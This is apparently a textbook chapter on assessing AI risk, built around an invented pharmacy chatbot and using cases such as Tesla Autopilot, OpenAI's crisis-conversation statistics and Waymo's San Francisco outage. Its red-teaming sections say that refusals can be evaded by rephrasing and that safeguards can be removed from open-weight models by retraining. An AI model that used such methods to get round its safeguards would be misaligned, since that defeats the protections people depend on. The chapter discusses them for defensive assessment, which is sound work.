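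The investigators could not determine why the driver wasn't paying attention, and a separate federal investigation found no defect in the design of the car's crash avoidance systems, so the crash doesn't by itself prove that the product was defective. Raji and Dobbe describe the driver as "bewildered and terrified" and unprepared to act, but the NTSB found no indication that he was aware of the truck. The finding about the design is better supported, since it rests on data from the car and on the roads where he was able to switch Autopilot on.

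In September 2016, Tesla changed the software so that after three warnings the steering feature switched off for an hour, or until the driver restarted the car. A year later, drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards that restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. A line in the pharmacy chain's terms of use that limits the assistant to the customer's own medicines would be about as ineffective at restricting use as Tesla's manual.

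### When is misuse foreseeable?

The driver used Autopilot in a way that the manual ruled out, but it's hard to call this surprising when the car allowed it. The EU's AI Act defines foreseeable misuse in terms of "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", which is nearly circular. Recital 65, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, is more helpful. Under it, providers of high-risk systems should cover uses that they can reasonably expect from "readily predictable human behaviour", given the particular system's characteristics and use, even if the instructions don't provide for them.

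The particular system matters because people expect different things from different products. For example, many people would ask a pharmacy's app about a rash, but few would ask a parking app.

The definition sets no minimum number of users. Suppose the pharmacy assistant has 200,000 users a week and one in 500 asks about somebody else's medicine. That is 400 people every week, and the chain could hardly call their behaviour unpredictable once it had counted them. A cynical company might therefore prefer not to count, so an assessor should report it as a problem if a company doesn't know how people use its product.

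### How researchers study real users

Interviews are a good way to learn what people believe. The pharmacy chain could have 20 customers ask the assistant a real question and describe what they think is happening while they wait. Interviews are much less reliable for learning how often something happens, because people forget and leave out what embarrasses them.

A trial measures what people manage to do with a system. For example, the chain could give 300 volunteers the same invented problem, such as a missed dose of a blood thinner, and randomly assign half to use the assistant and half to use a printed leaflet. If the assistant does well when testers type in the full problem, but volunteers who use it do no better than those with the leaflet, the assistant's users are probably leaving out details or misreading its answers.

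Researchers can also observe people in ordinary life. When the NTSB published its report, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute was filming the driver and the road in partly automated cars from five manufacturers. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent is the log of conversations, which may contain things users have told nobody else. In privacy-preserving log analysis, software removes names and sorts conversations into categories, and researchers see only totals. They may also leave out categories with so few people that somebody could recognise one of them.

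OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows what a company can learn from its traffic. OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations, asked outside mental health experts to review them, and estimated how many users fitted them in a given week:

- About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
- About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.
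- About 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025), so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people and 0.07% is about 560,000. The three groups add up to nearly 3 million, but the true total is lower because some people belong to more than one. These are weekly figures, though, and different people will be in crisis in different weeks, so the number over a year is probably much higher.

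Conversations with users who may be suicidal are easy to miss in a small sample. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A reviewer who read 500 random messages would have a 78% chance of seeing none.

Something so rare is also hard to measure, and OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change the results considerably. Suppose 1.2 million of 800 million users are at risk, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag about 1.08 million people correctly and about 800,000 by mistake, so more than 40% of its flags would be wrong. These error rates are hypothetical, and OpenAI doesn't publish its own alongside the estimates. The figure of 1.2 million is therefore best read as a rough indication of scale.

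OpenAI also estimates that recent changes to its models and safeguards reduced unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. That would be a large improvement, though experts disagree about what a good reply is. Clinicians who rated replies on the three topics agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. The figures describe only the replies, so finding out how the users fared would require interviews or some other follow-up.

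If OpenAI's 0.15% applied to the pharmacy assistant's 200,000 weekly users, about 300 would show signs of suicidal planning each week. The real number could be far lower, since people are less likely to confide in a pharmacy's app than in a general chatbot. But even a few such users would be a serious concern, because the assistant can reorder medicines and their questions might look like routine questions about doses.

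### Minors and other vulnerable users

On 14 October 2026, eight US states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, according to CNA's *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*. They allege that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be agreeable and engaging to earn users' trust, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions, encourages dangerous behaviour and helps people plan violence. The vulnerable users in the complaints include the elderly as well as children, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*.

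Iowa's lawyers cite a case close to the pharmacy assistant's work. According to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026), the parents of a teenage boy allege that ChatGPT told him a combination of drugs was safe and that the combination led to his death.

Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes Idaho's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, who alleges that people trusted and relied on ChatGPT more because OpenAI misled them into thinking it was safe and suitable for teenagers. An assessor who wants to know what users believe about a product should therefore read its advertisements as well as its instructions.

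OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading, age-specific protections" and will keep working with experts on further safeguards, although no system can be perfect. Its existing measures include parental controls, break reminders and default safeguards for users under 18 (McLaughlin, 2026, *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*). OpenAI intends ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over, and requires users under 18 to have permission from a parent or guardian. In response to an earlier lawsuit by Florida, the company also described a tool that predicts users' ages. Users whose age can't be predicted confidently get the more protective version (Washington Examiner, *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*). The states have not yet proved their allegations in court.

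Teenagers' use of chatbots is predictable, whatever the courts decide. McLaughlin cites a December 2025 Pew Research Center report in which 64% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they used chatbots, and about 30% used them every day. A rule about parental permission depends on teenagers obeying it, much as Tesla's manual depended on drivers following it. Age prediction doesn't need their cooperation, but an assessor would want to know how often it mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult. OpenAI claims that 90% of its teenage users use ChatGPT only for learning, skill-building or productivity. If so, a risk assessment should pay particular attention to the other 10%.

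Foreseeability has also come up in a separate case, brought against OpenAI in 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. The company denied their allegations and argued that any harm was due at least in part to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The EU's definition doesn't govern an American lawsuit, but it helps to separate two of these claims, because a use can be unintended and still easy to foresee. OpenAI published its estimates of suicidal users after Adam's death, so they don't establish what the company could have foreseen beforehand. Now that it has published them, it would be hard to argue that a suicidal user is unforeseeable.

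Age is only one source of vulnerability. Khlaaf's list of characteristics to consider also includes disability, language, pregnancy and health status. An assessor can go through the list for each group of users. Some vulnerability is temporary. For example, a usually healthy adult with a high fever may be no better than a child at spotting a wrong dose.

### The pharmacy assistant's user table

The table below applies the procedure to the pharmacy assistant. The entries are invented, and a real team would need evidence for each, especially for what people believe. The father is a bystander because the assistant uses none of his data and makes no decision about him. He takes the painkiller because he believes his daughter has checked it, and she believes the assistant has checked it.

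| Group | Person | Wants | Knows | Believes | Could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Customer asking about her own medicines | A quick answer without queuing | Everything she takes, including supermarket pills | The assistant knows all of it too | Her health, if the assistant misses a clash |
| Actual user | Daughter who looks after her father | To keep him safe | That the question is about him | The assistant checks the painkiller against his medicines | Her father |
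| Actual user | 15-year-old on a parent's account | Advice without telling the parent | Their real age, which the account hides | Nobody else will see the chat | Health, and privacy if the parent reads the history |
| Actual user | Customer in a suicidal crisis | Relief from distress | The real reason for a question about doses | Nobody will notice | Their life |
| Operator | Pharmacist on duty | To clear the orders without a mistake | The prescription, but not the conversation | The assistant passes on anything important | Their licence and their patients' trust |
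| Person the system makes a decision about | Patient whose repeat order the assistant refuses | Tablets before the old ones run out | How many are left | A pharmacist made the decision | Several days of treatment |
| Person whose data the system uses | Former customer | To keep old illnesses private | That they closed their account | The chain deleted their chats | Privacy |
| Bystander | The father | Less pain | That he takes a blood thinner | His daughter has checked with the pharmacy | His life, if he bleeds badly |

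## Who might misuse the system on purpose?

None of the people in that table means any harm. People who do mean harm call for a different method, because they hide what they are doing and try something else when a safeguard stops them. Security engineers use threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might abuse a system, what they want and how far they could get. For an AI system, an assessor can do this in seven steps:

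1. Name the actor. "Hackers" is too vague, since a jealous husband and a criminal gang call for different safeguards.
2. State what the actor wants, such as money, information, revenge or a drug.
3. Estimate the actor's skill and resources, including time and accomplices.
4. Work out what access the actor needs. It might be the public chat window, a customer's account, the staff's tools or the model itself.
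5. Describe the harm and who would suffer it.
6. Compare what the actor can do with the system and without it.
7. List the safeguards in the actor's way, with the evidence that each one works.

One possible attacker reorders a stranger's weight-loss injections to make money. He has no special skill and needs only one customer's password. His victim goes without treatment. A team could work this much out in ten minutes, but the sixth step is harder.

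### What does the system add?

An actor's marginal uplift is the harm the system lets them do beyond what they could do by the means they already have. Suppose thieves place 20 fraudulent reorders a year through the pharmacy chain's website. After the assistant launches, they place 26 a year, all through the chat because it is quicker. If nothing else changed, the uplift is six thefts a year, even though the assistant handled all 26. The chain needs to count the six extra thefts when deciding whether to launch the assistant, but it also needs to protect customers from all 26, whichever channel the thieves use.

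NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide by the US standards agency, gives one way to estimate uplift. The assessor breaks the crime into a chain of tasks and asks which of them the AI makes easier. The thief has to get into an account, place the order, collect the parcel and find a buyer, and the assistant helps him only with the order. If the staff check identity at the counter, ordering faster gains him very little, so the best safeguard against misuse of an AI system may be one that doesn't involve AI.

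Measuring only marginal uplift can also make a dangerous product look harmless. If ten companies each add a little risk, and each compares its product with those already on sale, all ten can truthfully report a small uplift. An assessor can guard against this by also comparing the system with what was available at a fixed date, such as the year before anyone offered such a product. Methods for measuring uplift are still new, and NIST is taking comments on a separate draft about them until 22 February 2027.

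### Security and safety

Khlaaf thinks AI researchers have overlooked the difference between security and safety when borrowing methods from security. A security team protects a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning that outsiders can't read or alter its data or shut it down. A safety team assesses whether the system could injure people or damage something they value, even if nobody has broken into it.

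Addressing malicious misuse requires both securing the system and looking for ways it could harm customers. If an intruder alters a customer's medication record, the system's security has failed, and the customer may then get dangerous advice. But a customer who depends on a medicine might press the assistant for early refills from their own account. The security team would see a normal login, so only somebody looking for harm to customers would ask how the assistant should respond to the tenth request in a week.

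Khlaaf recommends treating a threat as one kind of hazard and making the threat model part of the wider safety assessment. NIST may make a similar division in its incident-response guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

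Khlaaf also objects to borrowing the scores that security teams give to threats, such as those from DREAD and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Khlaaf cites earlier criticism that such scores are subjective and lack a rigorous basis. They also rate individual vulnerabilities, such as a flaw in a login page, rather than threats that arise from a system's overall design. They would not cover the customer who wants early refills, because that customer exploits no flaw in the code.

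### Red teaming

In security, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to find out whether its staff notice and respond. Khlaaf points out that AI companies often use the term for a process in which testers try to get harmful answers out of a language model and engineers then adjust it. This helps show what harm the model could do, but it doesn't test whether the company would notice an attacker. Khlaaf thinks "boundary testing" or "stress testing" would be a better name. A buyer who hears that a company red-teamed its product may assume that the company is ready for an attack.

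Red teaming is worth doing because it can find weaknesses that ordinary tests seldom reveal. NIST warns that safeguards are often brittle, and that a model trained to refuse a harmful request will often comply if somebody rephrases it. Ordinary testers seldom discover this because they don't keep trying. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes harmful outputs ranging from offensive language to subtler unethical answers that involved no violence. The paper also includes the instructions and statistical methods used, to help the field develop shared standards.

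NIST's draft has since made red-teaming more demanding. The red team gets a specific goal and a measure of success. Its members should be independent of the developer, have no reason to want to fail, and know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. The developer should compare the team's time, skill and money with a real attacker's, and make the task easier if the team has less. The developer should also consider waiving its terms of service so that testers don't hold back for fear of a lawsuit. The team may test the model without safeguards, then with them, and then inside the finished product.

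The pharmacy chain could give three testers an invented customer's account and a week to try to get a refill before it is due, with a bonus if they succeed. This would test the product far better than asking the language model a list of rude questions.

NIST also partly answers Khlaaf's objection. Elsewhere in the draft, it recommends red-teaming the tools that detect misuse and holding drills for urgent incidents. Both extend testing beyond the model to the company's own readiness.

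A system can be unsafe even if a red team fails to break it. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. A team that makes 200 attempts has about an 82% chance of failing every time, but attackers who make 5,000 attempts between them are almost certain to succeed at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures and from each other, so this calculation probably underestimates the risk.

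Many people who build on language models don't seem to consider deliberate misuse. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (Conti, Perinello and Salviati, 2026) reviewed 35 studies that applied such models to transport, mostly to help make decisions or predictions about things like traffic. Only two included any security measures, and only one assessed vulnerabilities even partially. These were research projects, and a company might do more before launching a product, but it would have to do that work from scratch.

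### NIST's seven objectives

NIST wrote its voluntary draft guidelines mainly for developers of dual-use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten public safety if misused. The current version is the second draft, from January 2025, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final one. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the agency revised the first draft after more than 70 experts commented, and gave more attention to marginal risk, open models and companies other than the original developer.

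The draft has seven objectives:

1. **Identify the risk.** Before training a model, the developer studies similar models already in use, writes a profile of each threat, and estimates the likelihood and impact of the harm.
2. **Plan.** It decides which safeguards each dangerous ability would require, and what to do if they turn out to be inadequate.
3. **Protect the model from theft.** This includes theft by employees. If a model would be safe only as long as nobody stole it, the developer shouldn't build it until the risk of theft is low enough.
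4. **Measure.** The developer tests what the model can do and has a red team attack the safeguards. Cheap tests come first and may show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If they don't, the developer moves on to slower and more realistic ones.
5. **Reduce the risk before release.** The developer adds safeguards, estimates the residual risk, and delays or limits the release if the risk is too high. It should consider leaving a margin of safety, since attackers will keep learning after the tests are over.
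6. **Monitor and respond.** Software scans for misuse, and people check what it finds. The developer also gives outsiders a way to report problems, rewards them for it, and promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith.
7. **Disclose.** The developer publishes its methods and results, and shares verified cases of misuse with others.

The objectives are in a sensible order. Under the first, NIST usefully suggests that developers document how earlier predictions of misuse compared with what happened. A company that did this for a few years would learn which kinds of predictions to trust.

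The pharmacy chain is outside the draft's main audience. NIST suggests that companies building on another developer's model give particular attention to the fifth and sixth objectives and start from the information that developer provides. But the developer's threat profiles will probably be about weapons and cyberattacks, and stolen weight-loss injections are too small a matter to appear in them, so the chain has to write its own profiles.

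### What developers expected and what they found

OpenAI's history shows that misuse is hard to predict. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company at first withheld its 2019 model GPT-2 because it was worried about malicious uses. It later came to prefer releasing systems step by step and learning from how people use them.

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its models, including GPT-3. It expected people to use GPT-3 for misleading political content, and Codex, a model that writes computer code, for malicious software. Over the next two years, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company stopped hundreds of actors, who had a much wider range of aims than it had planned for. Some used the models to advertise dubious medical products, and others to act out racist fantasies.

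The wrong forecast also led to a poor safeguard. Earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand, so OpenAI limited how much text its models could produce at once. In a trial, the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts that make misleading content look popular could be the greater danger. One case from 2026 fits this suspicion. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces six short posts, each from a different X account, that match a batch of comments one ChatGPT account had generated.

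Most of the misuses OpenAI originally feared did happen, though its list left out others. Influence operations are prominent in OpenAI's later reports, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes four case studies of covert ones. OpenAI published no breakdown of the hundreds of actors it stopped in the early years, so nobody outside the company can say how far off its forecast was.

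OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The ten cases in its June 2025 report included a job scam probably from Cambodia, comment spam apparently from the Philippines, and fraudulent attempts to get hired. In February 2026, the company described romance scams and fake legal services.

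Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published similar reports. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) covers a large extortion campaign, a North Korean scheme to get jobs under false pretences, and the sale of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. A 2026 report with the same title covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas ranging from scams to biological misuse.

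Most of these crimes predate AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) sums up the cyberattacks as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". OpenAI likewise found in October 2025 that criminals were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. The pharmacy chain could therefore start its threat model by listing the frauds that pharmacies already suffer and asking how much easier the assistant would make each one.

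An assessor could be wrong to dismiss an actor as too unskilled to be dangerous. The person who sold the ransomware had only basic coding skills. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, or how well they coordinate the work, rather than in technical skill.

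### What the reports leave out

These reports cover only the misuse that somebody detected. *Threat Intelligence* reports that Anthropic's investigators find cases through detection software, staff who enforce the company's rules, partners who share intelligence, and public sources. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and government propaganda campaigns make more interesting case studies than sales of fake vitamins.

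Each company also sees only part of what an abuser does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that criminals combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different models for different parts of the work. A request that looks harmless to one company might be the middle step of a fraud that began with another company's model.

Even the number of accounts is hard to interpret, because one actor can use many. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on more than 16 million exchanges with it. If this is true, three actors used nearly 30 times as many accounts as the 832 that Anthropic studied for cyber misuse. Those 832 accounts could belong to hundreds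 of criminals or to a few dozen.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described its safeguards as "generally effective". That may be true, but judging it requires an estimate of how many abusers the company missed, as well as a count of those it caught. A company could make a rough estimate by having a red team open 50 accounts and imitate known kinds of abuse. If its monitoring caught 30 of them, a count of 832 banned accounts would imply a true total of about 1,400. That estimate would probably still be too low, because real criminals have more reason to hide than testers do.

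The reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, but much weaker evidence of how common it is. When they don't mention some misuse, that is even weaker evidence that it doesn't happen. For example, apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its more powerful Fable or Mythos models. Those models might have better safeguards or fewer users, or people who misuse them might be harder to catch.

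### When anyone can download the model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can ban an abuser, add a filter or withdraw the model. It loses these options if it publishes the weights (the numbers set during training), because anyone can then run a copy. NIST warns that once weights are widely available, a developer can do very little to roll back a release or stop people from sharing and modifying the model. Users can run the model without any separate filter, and can remove safeguards from the model itself by training it further.

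An assessor has to treat an open-weight release as permanent. The red team should attack a version without safeguards and a version it has retrained, since abusers could have both. The margin of safety should also be larger, because people will still have the model when better tools for misusing it appear. NIST suggests that developers consider offering a model through their own servers first, to see how people use it before releasing the weights.

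Some safeguards against misuse remain in place after a model is released. In *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction*, Kangeter (2024) classes malicious use as a "downstream" risk, one that comes from how people use a model, but notes that developers can reduce it "upstream", while building the model. One way is to leave dangerous material out of the training data.

Suppose a developer removes material on cyberattacks from the training data, and the new model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of the 90% it would have scored otherwise. If the developer's previous model scored 30%, the new one still gains 50 percentage points rather than 60, so the safeguard cancels only a sixth of the increase.

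That would be a real reduction, even for people who had downloaded the model, but a modest one. A model with extensive programming knowledge can presumably infer much of what its developers left out, and a determined user could try to teach it the missing material. The test score also would not measure how many more real attacks would succeed.

An assessor should also count the advantages of open weights for honest users. The pharmacy chain could run such a model on its own servers, keep its customers' conversations away from an outside supplier, and be sure that nobody changed the model without warning. A release adds less to what bad actors can do if an equally capable model is already available to download.

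### The pharmacy assistant's actor table

Most people who might misuse the chain's system don't need a model that can hack. In the invented table below, only the criminal group has much technical skill, and several of the others log in with a correct password. The controlling partner is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because nothing is stolen and the victim may be afraid to complain. The safeguards are proposals, and a red team should test each one before the chain relies on it.

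| Actor | Aim | Skill and resources | Access needed | Harm | What the assistant adds | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | To sell weight-loss injections | Little skill | A stranger's password | The stranger misses a repeat prescription | A quicker order, but no help with collecting it | Identity check at the counter |
| Customer who depends on a medicine | More than the prescription allows | Persistence | Their own account | Overdose or deeper dependence | Many attempts without facing a pharmacist | Refill dates that the model can't override, and a call from a pharmacist after repeated requests |
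| Controlling partner | To find out what the victim takes and asks about | Knows the victim's habits | The victim's phone or password | Loss of privacy, threats or violence | Plain explanations of each medicine, and a history of private questions | Chats that customers can delete, and a discreet way to report a shared account |
| Dishonest employee | To sell or read private records | Knows the chain's checks | Staff tools | Exposure of many customers' illnesses | Conversations that the chain didn't previously hold | Access only for staff who need it, and a log of who opened what |
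| Criminal group | To extort money from the chain | High skill, money and time | The chain's servers or a supplier's | Exposure of records, and late medicines if the service stops | More data to steal, and new links between systems | Early deletion of chats, and a tested way to take orders without the assistant |
| Freeloader | To use the rented model for other work | Some programming | One or more customer accounts | Higher bills for the chain and slower answers for customers | A language model at somebody else's expense | A daily limit for each account |

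## What happens under conditions nobody planned for?

The shortage that brings double-strength tablets into the shop would not appear in the user table or the actor table, since it involves no unusual customer and no attacker. The assistant goes wrong because its makers assumed something about the world that stopped being true. Teams often rely on dozens of such assumptions without stating them, so the assessor begins by writing them down.

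### The operational design domain

Engineers of self-driving cars call this kind of statement an operational design domain, or ODD. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines it as the specific conditions under which an automated driving system should work. These conditions can concern the place, the time, the surroundings or the vehicle itself, including its speed and what its sensors can detect. A simple ODD might be "motorways, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 60 mph".

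In California, the ODD is also a legal limit, because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve it. On 21 November 2025, the DMV allowed Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, to operate in more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento.

Khlaaf complains that most assessments of algorithms measure a system's general properties without considering where people will use it, and proposes ODDs for AI systems of every kind. They would have five categories:

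- application or domain, such as health, finance or law
- users and agents, from customers to data labellers
- vector, meaning the part of the system through which a problem enters or spreads, such as a sensor, the training data, the model or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as age or disability
- assets, including data, computers, money and staff

The assessors work through the categories and ask what hazards could arise when the categories interact. Each hazard gets a row in a log, with a column for every category and another for the "trigger event". In one of Khlaaf's sample rows, the data used to train a skin cancer classifier represent some groups poorly. The trigger event is the use of the classifier on skin that isn't white, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. Recording the trigger separately is useful because the weakness exists from training onward, but a doctor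 whose patients are all white might never notice it.

These categories describe the system and its people better than they describe circumstances. An ODD for a car includes the weather and the roads, but a medicine shortage or a bank holiday has no obvious place among Khlaaf's five headings. Khlaaf encourages organisations to add their own, and the pharmacy chain should add one for circumstances. Its ODD might then read:

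*Adults ask in English about medicines on their own record. The record is less than 24 hours old. The tablets in the box have the strength stated on the prescription. A pharmacist is on duty and can reply within 15 minutes.*

Any sentence in this statement could turn out to be false, so the team needs a way to find out when one is. Software can easily check the age of a record, but it can't check the strength of the tablets unless somebody connects it to the stock system, which the team might not have thought to do before writing the sentence.

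The team also has to decide what the system should do outside the ODD. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues for an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly forces a vehicle out of its ODD. A car that runs into fog at 60 mph can't just switch off. The pharmacy assistant can stop answering and show a phone number, but a customer who has taken too many tablets at midnight needs that number to reach an emergency service rather than a closed shop.

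### A model without a boundary

A general-purpose language model will respond to almost any text, so it has no natural operational design domain (ODD). Khlaaf considers its risks impractical to evaluate as a whole because it has too many possible applications, and proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no certificate for a "generic" vehicle.

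This suits the pharmacy chain, which has only two uses to assess. It is much harder for a company whose chatbot is meant to help with almost anything, because it would need thousands of assessments. In practice, the company would have to start with the most dangerous uses, such as medical advice.

Either company also has to enforce its boundaries, since the written limits in Tesla's manual did little to restrain the driver near Williston.

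### Hazards without a fault

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. A newer one, ISO 21448, deals with vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing has malfunctioned. ISO calls this topic the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, and gives two reasons why a working system might behave dangerously. Its specification may be incomplete, for example because it omits an uncommon road sign, or its technology may not be good enough for the task, for example because a sensor's range is too short.

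A weakness of either kind can go unnoticed until a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, a car on a highway brakes because its emergency system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. The weakness is the system's poor perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

For the pharmacy assistant, the shortage is the triggering condition. The weakness is that the assistant takes the dose from the prescription without checking what is in the box. The chain could ask its wholesaler never to send a different strength, but a syrup in a new concentration would still cause the same mistake. Correcting the weakness is better because it also protects customers from triggers nobody has thought of.

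Harm may require several conditions at once. ISO describes a car that steers itself while a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. An accident happens only if one condition makes the car steer wrongly, another prevents the camera from detecting an inattentive driver, and the driver is inattentive at that moment.

Multiplying the probabilities of such conditions can understate how often they occur together, because they may be related. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that under ISO 21448 engineers have to account for the dependence between a triggering condition and the scenario in which it occurs. Suppose the pharmacy's link to the medication records is down 1% of the time, and so is the phone line to the pharmacist. If the outages are independent, both will be down 0.01% of the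 time. If the two share an internet connection, the figure could be close to 1%.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas. The examples here are for the pharmacy assistant:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a customer reorders her usual tablets | Area 2: the medication record is a week old |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a customer pastes in a whole leaflet, which nobody expected but which does no harm | Area 3: double-strength tablets, until somebody thinks of them |

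Engineers try to shrink the two unsafe areas. They look for scenarios in area 3, which move to area 2 once found, and then change the system until those scenarios belong in area 1. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) automates part of the search. Its software builds simulated spaces with obstacles such as clutter or narrow passages, and flags a layout as area 3 if the navigation system breaks a safety limit. The software can test many more layouts than people could build by hand, but only with the kinds of obstacle the simulation can represent.

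Reichenbächer and colleagues note that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Fixing fifty rare nuisances could therefore achieve less than fixing one common cause of overdoses. The system must also remain useful. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) includes reasonable availability as part of the aim, which rules out an assistant that avoids mistakes by answering every question with "ask your pharmacist".

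### The San Francisco power cut

ISO 21448 also covers remote staff who assist a vehicle, if their involvement can lead to hazards, and an incident in San Francisco shows why it should.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's engineers had planned for dark lights. Its robotaxis treat them as four-way stops, and the software sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

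Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and that they had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, which slowed the replies and left some cars waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

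Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark traffic signals. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. That is consistent with Waymo's figure, since 63 is just under 4% of the stops. SFCTA also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is probably the number of stops, because Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

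At least three of the cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold at least once, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. But a safeguard that depends on people can fail abruptly when demand exceeds their capacity. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 18 arrive each minute, nobody waits long. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and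 a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Repeatedly testing one car at one dark signal could never have revealed this problem.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, calls the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable". Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. The order in which staff help the cars then matters, and a system that treats every car as independent may choose a bad order.

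Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. These are sensible changes for the next power cut, but an earthquake could leave hundreds of cars needing help for other reasons, perhaps without a mobile network. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should require some proof that the company would handle an earthquake properly. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

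When a company can't make its system safe in some condition, the company or a regulator can remove that condition from the system's operational design domain (ODD). On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May, so an assessor shouldn't treat a hazard as resolved just because a company has released a fix.

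### When the right answer changes

Power outages end, but some changes in the world are permanent, and a system built on older information may keep giving advice that is no longer right.

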